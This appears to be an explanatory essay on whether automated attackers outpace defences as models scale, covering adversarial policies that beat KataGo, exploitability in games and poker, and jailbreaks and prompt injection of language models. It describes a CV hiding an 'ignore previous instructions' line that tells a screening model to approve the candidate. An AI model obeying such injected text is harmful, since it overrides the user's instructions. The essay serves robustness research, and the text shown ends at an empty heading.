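# Will automated attackers always outpace defences as AI models scale?

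## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

KataGo is an open-source computer program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program that beats KataGo in more than 97% of games. The second program loses to human amateurs, but its strange style of play leads KataGo into blunders that KataGo does not make against ordinary opponents. KataGo's developer responded by training KataGo on positions like those that had caused the blunders, and researchers then trained new opponents that beat the improved versions.

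Language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, now go through a similar contest. Developers train one model to make another misbehave and train the other to resist. Will these automated attackers always outpace the defences as models grow? Answering that takes some vocabulary from game theory and machine learning, and some care with the word "always", which covers at least three different claims.

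### How Go programs learn and choose moves

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses, so each player faces an opponent who wants them to fail.

The strongest Go programs learn by self-play, in which an agent improves by playing copies of itself. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) lists chess, Go and the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft among the games in which self-play has produced programs that outperform humans. *Beyond the Board*, an article from the research group FAR.AI, dates this in Go to 2016, when AlphaGo defeated the top player Lee Sedol. The Go program KataGo is stronger than AlphaGo was.

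KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network is a large mathematical function whose internal numbers change during training. Given a board position, it produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search reads ahead as a human player would, trying a promising move, then a likely reply, then a reply to that, and it uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. During self-play, the network learns to predict which moves the search will choose and who will win, so it can guide the next round of searching better.

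A program's thinking time is measured in visits, the number of positions its search examines before each move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits. Experimenters can set the number far higher, and Wang and colleagues went up to 10 million, so they can test whether more visits alone let a program escape an attack.

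### Average strength and worst-case robustness

People usually judge an AI system by its average-case performance, meaning how well it does against the opponents or inputs it normally meets. Ratings of Go programs and exam-style tests of language models both measure this. Robustness is how well a system performs in the worst case, when someone is trying to make it fail. A system can do very well on average and still have a terrible worst case if the situations where it fails are too rare to turn up in ordinary use.

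There was a decent argument that Go programs would be an exception. In self-play the opponent is always trying to win, so training should expose and remove any weakness that is easy to find. Wang and colleagues knew some weaknesses had to remain, because Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions and perfect play is out of reach. But those weaknesses could have been very hard to find.

Researchers look for them by training one agent, the adversary, to make another agent, the victim, fail. Researchers who study language models usually call the victim the "target". In the Go experiments, the victim stays fixed while the adversary learns. The adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player. It can run the victim's network on any position during training, but it has no access to the network's internal numbers.

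Any Go program that plays less than perfectly can be beaten, so robustness has to mean something other than never losing. Tseng and colleagues propose three measures. A program is human-robust if no adversary can make it commit losing blunders that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. Its training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an adversary that beats it at a chosen rate, where the adversary may use no more computation per move than the program does. Its inference-compute robustness is how quickly its results against an adversary improve with extra thinking time.

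Training-compute robustness has an upper limit, because anyone with enough compute can repeat the victim's whole training and produce a copy that wins half its games against the original. An adversary that beats the victim is therefore evidence of a special weakness if it took much less compute to train than the victim, but not if it took as much. The evidence is stronger if the adversary also loses to players the victim beats easily.

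The obvious remedy is adversarial training, which means training a system on attacks so that it learns to withstand them. Whether this appears to work depends heavily on whether the test uses fixed or adaptive attacks. A fixed attack stays the same after the defence is built, while an adaptive attack is designed or retrained against the finished defence. Tseng and colleagues found that their defended programs nearly always beat the adversaries they had trained against when given a modest amount of search, but still lost to newly trained ones. Since a determined attacker will adapt, good results against fixed attacks are weak evidence of security.

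### Attacks on language models

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. The attacker here is the user. Common methods include rewording the request or presenting it as part of a fictional role-play.

Prompt injection is text planted in a model's input to override the instructions of its user or developer. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model obeys, it has treated data as a command. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's account of a model trained to attack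 other models, calls this an indirect injection because the text arrives through a document, web page or tool. In a direct injection, the user types the overriding text into the chat.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace prompt injection to the practice of designing applications to join untrusted text to trusted instructions in a single prompt. Databases once had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Engineers fixed it by making databases handle data and commands separately. David C argues that this fix won't work for language models, because a model only predicts the next piece of text and has no built-in boundary between data and instructions.

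The usual measure for all these attacks is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which an attack makes the target fail. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "judge" for whatever decides whether the target failed, which can be a person, a simple program that looks for certain phrases, or another language model. The paper imagines a new jailbreaking method that succeeds 65% of the time and an older one that succeeds 40% of the time. Comparing these rates means little if the two methods were tested with different judges, different sets of harmful requests or different numbers of attempts. The paper likens this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

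The number of attempts can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. If a single attempt works 5% of the time and attempts are independent, at least one of twenty attempts works about 64% of the time. Wallace and colleagues count a test case as a success when at least one attack on it works. That rule is reasonable for an attacker who can keep trying, but the resulting figure is not comparable to a success rate for single attempts.

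### Three claims inside "always"

The existence claim is that every defended system has some working attack. The cost claim is that it costs less to find that attack than to prevent it. The trend claim is that as models get larger, the cost of finding an attack falls relative to the cost of preventing it.

These are easy to confuse, and an invented example shows why they should be kept separate. A company releases a small model and later a large one. For each model, the company spends some days of computing on defence, and an outsider spends some on finding an attack that works.

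| Invented case | Small model: attack days / defence days | Large model: attack days / defence days | Existence | Cost | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 / 100 | 60 / 200 | True | True | False |
| B | 500 / 100 | 300 / 100 | True | False | True |
| C | 10 / 100 | 10 / 1,000 | True | True | True |

In case A the outsider gets in both times and spends less than the company, but this advantage shrinks as the model grows. The attack costs a tenth as much as the defence for the small model and three tenths as much for the large one. In case B attacking costs more than defending throughout, but the attacker's position improves as the model grows. "Someone always breaks the model" is true in all three cases, but it would be a poor guide to what the company should expect next.

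The claim that attacks exist is the easiest to support and, taken alone, the least alarming, because an attack can exist even if finding it would take a thousand years of computing. David C makes a cautious version of this claim when he writes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated. He concludes that developers should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and keep language models out of systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

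Real systems also show that attacks can become harder to find without disappearing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models for the British government. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks, which override safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. But between two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose about 40-fold. This is good news for defenders, but it concerns one pair of models in one of the most heavily defended areas, and AISI warns that safeguards vary hugely between providers and types of request. The figure also measures only the attacker's effort. Without knowing how much effort the developers put into safeguards, nobody can say whether the ratio of attacker to defender effort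 rose or fell.

The cost claim is also ambiguous, because "preventing" an attack could mean blocking one known attack or blocking every attack that a new adversary might discover. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website of the Go research project, describes defending against any fixed attack as quick and easy, and Tseng and colleagues found that it took few resources relative to the attack. Blocking every possible attack is much harder, and none of the defences they tested achieved it. A defender can therefore use fewer resources than the attacker in each exchange and still never be secure, so in the cost claim "preventing" has to mean stopping adaptive attackers.

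### How far Go can stand in for language models

Go is useful as a test mainly because robustness seems easy to achieve there. The programs are already far stronger than people, so a general lack of skill cannot explain their failures. An attacker can make only legal moves. The game is adversarial by nature, and its score is indisputable. Playing well does not conflict with playing safely, since perfect play would be both. Defenders also had a specific weakness to work on, one that people can explain to a novice. Tseng and colleagues conclude that if robustness cannot be achieved in Go, it will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended applications.

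Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give reasons to agree in *Position*. Earlier research on attacks dealt mostly with image classifiers and kept the problem manageable by allowing the attacker only tiny changes, such as shifting each pixel by at most 8 parts in 255. Text has no comparable limit, because any input might produce a harmful answer. It is also unclear what should count as an attack. A user who asks a model to repeat a harmful passage will get harmful text back without discovering anything. Scoring is unreliable too, because many automated judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even when the content is harmless.

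A language model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so any measure of defence must also measure helpfulness. Wallace and colleagues train for both by rewarding the defending model for resisting the attack and for finishing its original task.

Some differences between Go programs and language models favour the defender of a language model, which weakens the argument that whatever fails in Go must fail everywhere. A Go program has to answer each move, while a language model can decline a request. The victim in the Go experiments never changes during the attack, whereas a company can monitor its users, add filters and update its model. Rando and colleagues discuss the view that preventing jailbreaks is the simpler problem, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. They are unconvinced, since an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking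 questions. The weakness in Go may also come from self-play, which Tseng and colleagues consider a likely cause. Language models learn first from large amounts of text, so they may not share it. The Go results are strong evidence that high average skill does not bring robustness with it, but much weaker evidence about how much effort attack and defence will take for a language model.

Rando and colleagues observed that the best attacks on language models often came from human experts, because automated search worked poorly on text. Since then, Wallace and colleagues report, OpenAI's trained attacker has found working attacks in more test scenarios than human testers did. This brings language models closer to Go, where a machine learns by practice how to beat one particular opponent.

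## How exploitability is defined and measured

A machine that practises against one fixed opponent is searching for a best response, the strategy that scores highest against that opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a best response can be calculated by hand. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and a player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock, loses to scissors and ties with paper, for an average gain of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 per round. Always playing rock would gain nothing, and always playing scissors would lose 0.1. Any mixture of the three would score somewhere in between, so always playing paper is the best response.

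The value of a game is the average score when both sides play perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors it is zero, because a player who picks each move a third of the time breaks even against everyone. The exploitability of a strategy s is the amount that a best response wins from it beyond that value:

exploitability(s) = (max over t of u(t, s)) − v

Here t is any strategy the opponent might use, u(t, s) is the opponent's average score with t, and v is what the opponent would score if both sides played perfectly. The player in the example has an exploitability of 0.1 − 0 = 0.1. Subtracting v changes nothing in rock-paper-scissors, but it matters in games that favour one side, where even a perfect player loses on average when playing the disadvantaged side.

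Constant paper is the best response here, but it is a much worse strategy than the one it beats. It loses every round to constant scissors, so its exploitability is 1, ten times that of its victim. Similarly, an adversary that beats KataGo can still lose to amateurs.

Researchers often report one figure for both players. NashConv adds up how much each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other player changes nothing. Writing BR(s) for a best response to s:

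NashConv = [u1(BR(s2), s2) − u1(s1, s2)] + [u2(s1, BR(s1)) − u2(s1, s2)]

In a zero-sum game the two subtracted terms cancel, so NashConv is the sum of what the two best responders would win. If both players use the 40-30-30 strategy, NashConv is 0.2. If one of them changes to equal thirds, it is 0.1. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) defines exploitability as NashConv divided by the number of players, so a reader who confuses the two measures when comparing published numbers can be wrong by a factor of two.

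### Why an unexploitable strategy exists

John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928. It covers two-player zero-sum games in which each side has finitely many options and may choose among them at random. With u now standing for the first player's average score:

max over s of min over t of u(s, t) = min over t of max over s of u(s, t)

On the left, the first player commits to a strategy and the second player, knowing it, chooses the best reply. On the right, the second player commits first. The two sides are equal, so committing first is no disadvantage. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player can announce that they will play each move with probability one third and still break even on average, as long as the next throw stays secret. Each player therefore has a strategy that guarantees at least the value of the game against every opponent, even one who knows the strategy, so its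 exploitability is zero. When both players use such strategies, neither can gain by changing alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

Go has no hidden information and no chance, so perfect play doesn't require randomness. In a finite two-player game of this kind, either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. This result is usually named after Ernst Zermelo, who wrote about chess in 1913, although Schwalbe and Walker show in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* that most modern versions of the theorem only partly match what he did, and that Kőnig and Kalmár later extended the work. The reasoning starts from finished positions, whose results are known, and uses them to settle the positions one move earlier, and so on back to the empty board. In Go, rules against repeating a position keep the game finite, and White's compensation for moving second usually includes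 half a point, which rules out draws. One colour must then have a winning strategy, although nobody knows what it is on a full board.

The gaps in Go programs are therefore failures of learning, since nothing in the game makes them necessary. The theorem shows that a perfect strategy exists, but not that a neural network on a computer of realistic size could find or store it. Resisting the known attacks takes much less than perfect play, however. According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur can find the right defensive moves virtually every time.

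### Why ratings miss it

Go and chess players usually measure strength with Elo ratings. If two players' ratings differ by d points, the higher-rated player's predicted score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), or about 76% for a 200-point lead. The ratings are based on past games, so they depend on which players took part.

In a rock-paper-scissors league where everyone else chooses each move with equal probability, a newcomer who always plays rock will break even and earn an average rating. The newcomer's exploitability is 1, the worst possible, and everyone else's is 0, but the league's results don't reflect the difference. Elo also assumes that strength is transitive. Three players who always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively would end up with equal ratings, so the formula would predict even matches between them, although every match has a certain winner.

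Ranking methods that do not assume transitivity can handle the cycles. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) uses two such methods to rank programs across more than 400 game environments. These methods still only compare programs entered in the tournament, so if nobody enters a best response to the winner, the results will not show the winner's weakness.

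### Exact answers in small games

Fixing one player's strategy turns the game into a single-player problem for the responder, with the opponent's moves as another source of chance. In a small game, a computer can solve this problem exactly by working backwards from the end. At each of the responder's decisions it keeps the option with the best average result, and at each of the opponent's decisions it averages over what the opponent might do. In card games, the responder has to act the same way in all situations it cannot tell apart, so the computer weights those situations by how likely each one is, given how the opponent plays.

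Leduc hold'em, a toy version of poker with six cards and two betting rounds, is a popular place to do this. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, computed a strategy for it with an exploitability below one millionth. They then distorted that strategy to produce twelve flawed opponents and measured each one exactly. The results ran from 0.15 big blinds per hand for a slightly passive player to 1.26 for a wildly aggressive one. (The big blind, a forced opening bet in full-size poker, is the usual unit for winnings.)

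*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) shows that an exact best response can also serve as a safety check. Its agent departs from perfect play to profit from weak opponents, which makes the agent itself exploitable. Before using a new strategy, the agent computes the best response to it over the whole game and discards the strategy if the possible loss exceeds a preset limit. In one comparison, the resulting strategy had an exploitability of 0.15, while a method that used the same information about the opponent without the check reached 2.04. The limit on average losses holds against any opponent, even one who adapts with full knowledge of the agent's strategy, but this guarantee depends on searching the whole game.

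Few interesting games are small enough for researchers to compute an exact best response. Two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes has about 10^14 decision points, and researchers essentially solved it in 2015, using more than 900 processor-years of computation. The no-limit version, where players can bet any number of their remaining chips, has more than 10^160 decision points. Computing an exact best response is infeasible for that version and for Go.

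### A quick estimate for poker

In 2016 the best no-limit poker programs generally grouped similar hands together, allowed only a few bet sizes, computed near-perfect play for this simplified game and translated the result back to real poker. Nobody could say how exploitable the resulting strategies were. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response, a method for estimating exploitability with little computation.

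The method plays ordinary hands against a program whose strategy it can query. It keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 two-card hands the program might hold. Whenever the program acts, the method multiplies each probability by how often the program would take that action with that hand, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. On its own turn, it estimates the average gain from each option, assuming nobody bets again.

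Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, the method has no bet to match, and it has a 50% chance of winning. Checking (staying in without betting) is worth 50 chips. If the method bets 100 instead, the program will fold half of its possible hands. The remaining hands are stronger, so the method's chance of winning against them drops to, say, 40%. Betting is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (0.4 × 200 − 0.6 × 100) = 60 chips, so the method bets because that is more than checking is worth.

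Local best response plays legal poker, so it cannot win more on average than a true best response would, and its winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability. Lisý and Bowling tested four competition programs, including the second- and third-placed entries from 2016, and every one lost more than 3.18 big blinds per hand. A player who folds every hand immediately loses only 0.75. In the competition, less than 0.024 big blinds per hand had separated the top three in their matches. The third-placed program, Act1, was less exploitable in these tests than Slumbot, which had beaten it.

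Most of the programs' losses came from the way they grouped hands. They played their simplified game almost perfectly, but the exploiter could distinguish between cards that they treated as the same.

The same experiments show how far a lower bound can fall short. In each pair of table rows, the program under attack is the same and only the exploiter's options differ.

| Program under attack | Exploiter's betting options | Exploiter's winnings, big blinds per hand |
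|---|---|---|
| Always calls | Pot-sized or all-in, in any round | 34 |
| Always calls | Pot-sized or all-in, last two rounds only | 49 |
| Slumbot | 56 bets, in any round | 0.76 |
| Slumbot | 56 bets, last two rounds only | 3.76 |
| Program that does not group hands | Pot-sized or all-in, last two rounds only | −0.54 |
| Program that does not group hands | 56 bets, last two rounds only | 2.40 |

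The true figure for the player who always calls is about 50. Restricting the exploiter to the later rounds helps because it is greedy and otherwise makes large bets before seeing enough cards. In the fifth row the exploiter loses, although an exact best response limited to the same bet sizes would have won 0.09. A researcher who stopped there would have missed a weakness worth at least 2.40 big blinds per hand. Although a successful exploit proves that a weakness exists, a search may fail only because the exploiter is poor.

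### Exploiters that learn

Local best response relies on a rule of thumb about poker that has no obvious counterpart in other games. In their algorithm, ISMCTS-BR, Timbers and colleagues replaced that rule with a neural network that learns from experience which positions are good against the particular victim.

1. Freeze the victim.
2. On each of the exploiter's turns, draw a guess at the victim's hidden information, using probabilities worked out from the victim's earlier actions. In Go nothing is hidden and this step drops out.
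3. Read ahead from there. For the exploiter's own moves, favour those that look promising or that the search has rarely tried. For the victim's moves, use the victim's own policy.
4. On reaching a new position, take the exploiter's network's estimate of the final score, or the real score if the game is over. After many repetitions, choose a move according to how often the search tried each one.
5. Train the network on the results of the games and the search's choices, as in self-play.

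Strong Go programs already learn in mostly the same way. The main change is the third step. An ordinary Go program assumes that its opponent will reply about as well as it would, so it rejects any move that a good player would punish. The exploiter's search instead uses the replies that this victim would actually make, so it can choose a terrible move if the victim would fail to punish it.

The researchers first tested the algorithm in seven small games where they could compute the exact answer. Against deliberately imperfect approximations of equilibrium play, the learned exploiter achieved between 95% and 99.9% of the exact NashConv. It did less well in full-size no-limit poker, where it won 1.26 big blinds per hand from a reconstruction of Slumbot. Local best response, a rule of thumb tuned by restricting its betting to the later rounds, had won as much as 4.02 from the original Slumbot.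 The learned exploiter needed no poker knowledge, but it won less than a third as much.

Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters against two Go programs built on the design of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learns purely by self-play. The programs differed in how they learned to estimate the chance of winning. The weaker program won 23% of its games against the stronger one, yet the exploiter won roughly 20% of its games against the weaker program and 40% against the stronger one. Timbers and colleagues conclude that a developer who chose between the programs by direct matches would overlook their worst-case performance.

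The conclusion is sound, but these two numbers are weak support for it. A copy of the victim would win half its games, so an exploiter that wins 20% or 40% has not shown any special weakness in the victim. The researchers then changed the training schedule. The exploiter first played a victim that ran one search simulation per move, and the number was then raised to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally the full 800. Its win rate rose to around 90%. The victims were no weaker than before, so the earlier figures had mostly measured how well the exploiter was trained. Those figures do suggest that the same amount of training was more effective against one program than the other.

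The difficulty of learning to exploit a strategy is worth measuring separately from its exploitability. In Leduc hold'em, Timbers and colleagues compared a player who always folds, which anyone can work out how to beat, with a partly trained strategy. Their exact exploitabilities were almost identical, at 1 and 1.01, but the exploiter had a harder time learning to beat the partly trained strategy.

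*Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) measured how hard a program was to exploit at different stages of its training. The program, Solly, learned by self-play to play a reduced form of Liar's Poker, in which players hold private digits and bid on how often a digit occurs across all hands, until the others challenge. The researchers saved copies of Solly during training and trained new exploiters against each copy for a million steps. In the three-player game, where one exploiter faces two Sollys, a player who won every round with a successful bid would earn 2 per round. The exploiters earned about 1.0 per round against a copy that had trained for only 10,000 steps, and about 0.25 against much later copies.

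The exploiters may have earned less because self-play removed weaknesses, or because the remaining weaknesses became harder to find with a training budget that stayed the same throughout. Dewey and colleagues tried an exploiter with hidden layers four times as large, and it did no better, so a shortage of network capacity is an unlikely explanation. They still describe their scores as lower bounds. With three players, equilibrium play no longer guarantees a value v against all opponents, so there is nothing to subtract and the score is the exploiter's winnings.

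### Robustness as the cost of an attack

Exact exploitability would be a poor measure for Go even if someone could compute it. A program that always makes the same move in the same position, playing the colour that wins under perfect play, either wins every possible game or loses every time to some sequence of moves. Almost certainly, every existing program can be beaten this way, so a superhuman program and a beginner's would both get the worst possible score. Tseng and colleagues avoid this problem by proposing three other measures, which cover the kind of mistake an attack produces, the resources the attack takes, and whether more computation per move prevents it.

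Human robustness means making no losing blunders that a person would avoid. It needs a careful definition because Go programs are usually much better than people. Tseng and colleagues imagine an all-knowing observer who picks the moments at which a person of ordinary skill takes over from the program. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. The observer picks the moments because a person could not be expected to foresee when a superhuman program will go wrong. The result must be consistent to rule out lucky guesses, and intentional to rule out good moves made for bad reasons, as when a beginner wastes turns capturing stones that are already lost and happens to block an attack.

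The definition must also specify which opponents count. Otherwise one could invent an opponent that plays unbeatably but resigns as soon as it detects a human, and every program would fail the test.

Training-compute robustness is the amount of training compute an adversary needs to beat the victim in a given share of games. At level p, the adversary must win at least a share 1 − p of games, so at the 10% level it must win at least 90%. Dividing this compute by the victim's own training compute gives a relative figure for comparing programs of different sizes. The figure depends on the attacker's access. An attacker who can copy the victim's weights, which the Go experiments do not allow, gets a 50% win rate with no training.

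Measuring the minimum resources needed to train a successful adversary has the same problem as measuring exploitability, except that it gives an upper bound instead of a lower one. Finding the true minimum would mean trying every possible way of training an adversary. Each successful adversary shows that the minimum is at most the resources used to train it, and a later one may need fewer. The measured robustness of a program that nobody has attacked can therefore only go down.

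Tseng and colleagues provide a baseline for inference-compute robustness, which concerns extra thinking time. They have the program play against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search, and record how quickly its win rate rises as its own search grows. If its win rate against an adversary rises much more slowly, the extra search is not fixing the weakness.

A program can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Two of the adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained needed little compute and provoked blunders that an amateur would avoid, but they became much less effective when the victim searched more. A developer who can run the extra search can use it as a defence against such adversaries, but not against one that keeps winning at high search.

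### From exploitability to attack success rates

Researchers who test language models report attack success rates instead of exploitability, usually within a budget of attempts or computation. This replaces every part of the exploitability formula with something weaker.

The value v cannot be calculated for a conversation, because there is no agreed score and no known perfect strategy. An attack success rate of 5% therefore cannot be compared with the best that any equally useful model could achieve. A judge's yes or no replaces the average score u, and it may count a vague outline of a harmful procedure the same as complete instructions.

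In practice, researchers replace the maximum over all strategies with the attacks that one method found. The resulting success rate is a lower bound, like the poker figures, but there are no small cases like Leduc hold'em for checking how close the method comes to the true value. The success rate is also usually an average over test cases, which can hide a best response. Suppose one model always answers one harmful request out of a hundred and always refuses the rest, while a second model answers each of the hundred 1% of the time. With one attempt per request, both have a success rate of 1%. An attacker who wants the one answer the first model gives will get it on the first attempt, but would need about a hundred attempts to get it from the second model.

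Setting a budget improves on pure exploitability because it accounts for the attacker's effort. Training-compute robustness measures the least effort needed to reach a chosen success rate, while a budgeted test measures the success rate at a chosen level of effort. Each gives one point on the curve relating effort to success, which reveals little about the rest of the curve. For example, attacks on two models might both succeed in 5% of cases after 100 attempts, but after 10,000 attempts succeed in 6% of cases for one model and 80% for the other. Testing at several budgets would reveal this difference.

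## How a weak opponent was trained to beat superhuman Go programs

Researchers trained adversaries against simulated robots before they tried the method on Go programs. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked robots with jointed limbs that compete in simple contests, such as one where a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Another team had trained these robots by self-play for 680 million to 1,360 million steps of simulation. Gleave and colleagues froze each trained robot, the victim, and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. The adversary could play the victim without limit but had no access to its internal numbers. Training the adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

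The resulting blocker never stands up. It drops to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. This blocker won 86% of its games, while an ordinary blocker trained by self-play won 47% against the same runner.

The adversary won through what the runner observed, not by physically obstructing it. When the researchers blinded the runner by fixing its reading of the blocker's position at a typical starting value, it beat the adversary 99% of the time. The blinded runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, which won 78% of games instead of 47%. Unfamiliar behaviour alone did not explain the adversary's wins, because a blocker that moved at random and one that lay limp each won less than 1% of the time.

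Results in other contests were weaker. In sumo wrestling a player loses by falling, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle the adversary. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did. It also did poorly when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies with fewer joints, which gave it fewer ways to affect what the victim observed.

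These attacks may have worked only because the victims were weak. The victims played far below human level, and Wang and colleagues point out that in such simulations a small change in the victim's movements is often enough to make it lose. Better training might have removed the problem. Timbers and colleagues attacked a stronger victim, a private copy of AlphaZero, but Wang and colleagues could only roughly estimate its strength, putting it between the level of the world's top 300 players and slightly above the best human. KataGo with a few thousand visits per move is far stronger than any human.

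### How the adversary learned

Wang and colleagues adapted KataGo's own training method by replacing self-play with victim-play, in which the adversary plays a frozen KataGo. The adversary learns only from its own turns, because the aim is to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. The adversary's small network needed about a fiftieth of the computation KataGo's needs to evaluate a position. It started with random weights, so it inherited none of KataGo's skill.

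The adversary's search uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, much as the exploiter built by Timbers and colleagues does with its victim. Wang and colleagues mostly used a simplified version that draws each reply straight from the network, as if KataGo did no searching. An exact version would rerun KataGo's search for each reply, which multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. The adversary sometimes loses a game because of this simplification. It may delay a winning capture because its search predicts that KataGo will leave the stones undefended, but KataGo then searches and defends them.

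A network that starts from random numbers loses every game to a strong opponent, so it has little to learn from. The researchers therefore used a curriculum, a series of gradually stronger victims. KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training, so the adversary could start against an early one and move to a later one once it won more than half its games. In the longer of two training runs, the adversary played against eleven networks without search, then against the strongest one with search, starting at 2 visits per move and doubling up to 131,072. It had to win 75% of games before each doubling.

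### The passing attack

The first training run produced an adversary that wins by getting KataGo to end the game too early. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group in Go, and a player captures a group by filling the last empty point next to it. Stones still on the board are "dead" if they cannot avoid capture. The game ends when both players pass in turn. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting.

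Computer matches need a scoring rule that doesn't require the players to agree on which stones are dead. Wang and colleagues used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules. Each player gets a point for every stone on the board and for every empty point in areas that touch only that player's stones. Dead stones stay on the board unless the stones surrounding them are so secure that the enemy could not capture those surrounding stones with any number of unanswered moves.

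In this invented position on a 5-by-5 board, A marks the adversary's stones, K marks KataGo's, and dots are empty points:

```
. A K . .
. A K . .
. A K . A
. A K . .
. A K . .
```

Human players would agree that the lone A on the right is dead and remove it, leaving KataGo with 15 points (5 stones and 10 empty points) and the adversary with 10. Under the automatic rule, the lone stone stays. The nine empty points around it then touch both colours and count for neither player, so the adversary wins by 11 points to 5. Both counts leave out White's compensation for moving second. KataGo can still win by playing on and capturing the stone, but if it passes, the adversary also passes and the game ends.

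On a full-size board, the adversary secures one corner and scatters weak stones through the rest. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. In 247 of 250 sampled games, KataGo passed and lost. After its last move, KataGo predicted on average that it would win by 135 points, when it was one move from losing by 86.

Training this adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, but the attack fails when KataGo does a little search. *Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, reports that the attack works up to about 8 visits per move. At 8 visits, the adversary won 88% of games when its search simulated KataGo's exactly, but only 15% with the version that takes less computation. At 16 visits, it won only 8% even with exact simulation.

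The researchers then patched KataGo with a rule that forbids it from passing while it has any legal move outside its own secure territory. The patched program was about as strong as the original, and the passing adversary lost every game against it. The researchers trained a new adversary from scratch against the patched version.

### The cyclic attack

The new adversary gets KataGo to build a group that loops around and joins up with itself, and then captures the whole loop. This simplified position, also invented, shows a small part of a larger board:

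```
. A A A A A .
A K K K K K A
A K A A A K A
A K A . A K A
A K A A A K A
A K K K K K .
. A A A A A A
```

KataGo's 16 stones form a ring around eight of the adversary's stones, and more of the adversary's stones surround the ring. The only empty point next to the ring is at the right-hand end of the sixth row. If the adversary moves next, it plays there and captures all 16 stones. KataGo can save the ring if it moves first, by playing in the centre and capturing the eight inner stones. In real games the ring is larger, and the last chance to save it usually comes several moves before the capture.

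*Game analysis*, another page on the project's website, follows one game against the patched KataGo with 1,600 visits. The adversary opened badly, and by move 9 KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 90%. From move 20 the adversary built a small square group in one corner area. Any experienced player would have considered the group dead, and KataGo surrounded it. From move 74 the adversary used those stones to help encircle KataGo's surrounding group, and completing the circle took more than 100 moves. Until move 189 KataGo could have saved its group with a move that someone who had played for a few months might find. It played elsewhere and lost by 83.5 points.

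KataGo's predicted chance of winning often stays above 99% until just before the capture. In another game, played with 4,096 visits, the prediction fell from 91% to below 1% in one turn. It then returned to above 99% and swung down, up and down again before KataGo lost the group.

The adversary learned this plan slowly. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player on the research team, examined games from different stages of its training. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was capturing large groups that had few empty points beside them, but most of those groups were not rings. This method beat KataGo when KataGo played without search, but almost never worked when it searched with 4,096 visits. Rings became the usual method at around 270 million steps. The adversary began to win consistently against a deeply searching KataGo only near 500 million steps, by setting traps that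 became inescapable more moves before the capture.

The finished adversary used 600 visits per move in all the matches below, which were against KataGo without the patch.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The last two rates are rough, since a measured 72% over 50 games is compatible with a true rate of about 58% to 84%. More search clearly helps KataGo, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and even much more search may not be enough. The researchers took five positions from games KataGo had lost with a million visits, each the last point at which it could still have won. When they gave it a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

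### Other programs and human attackers

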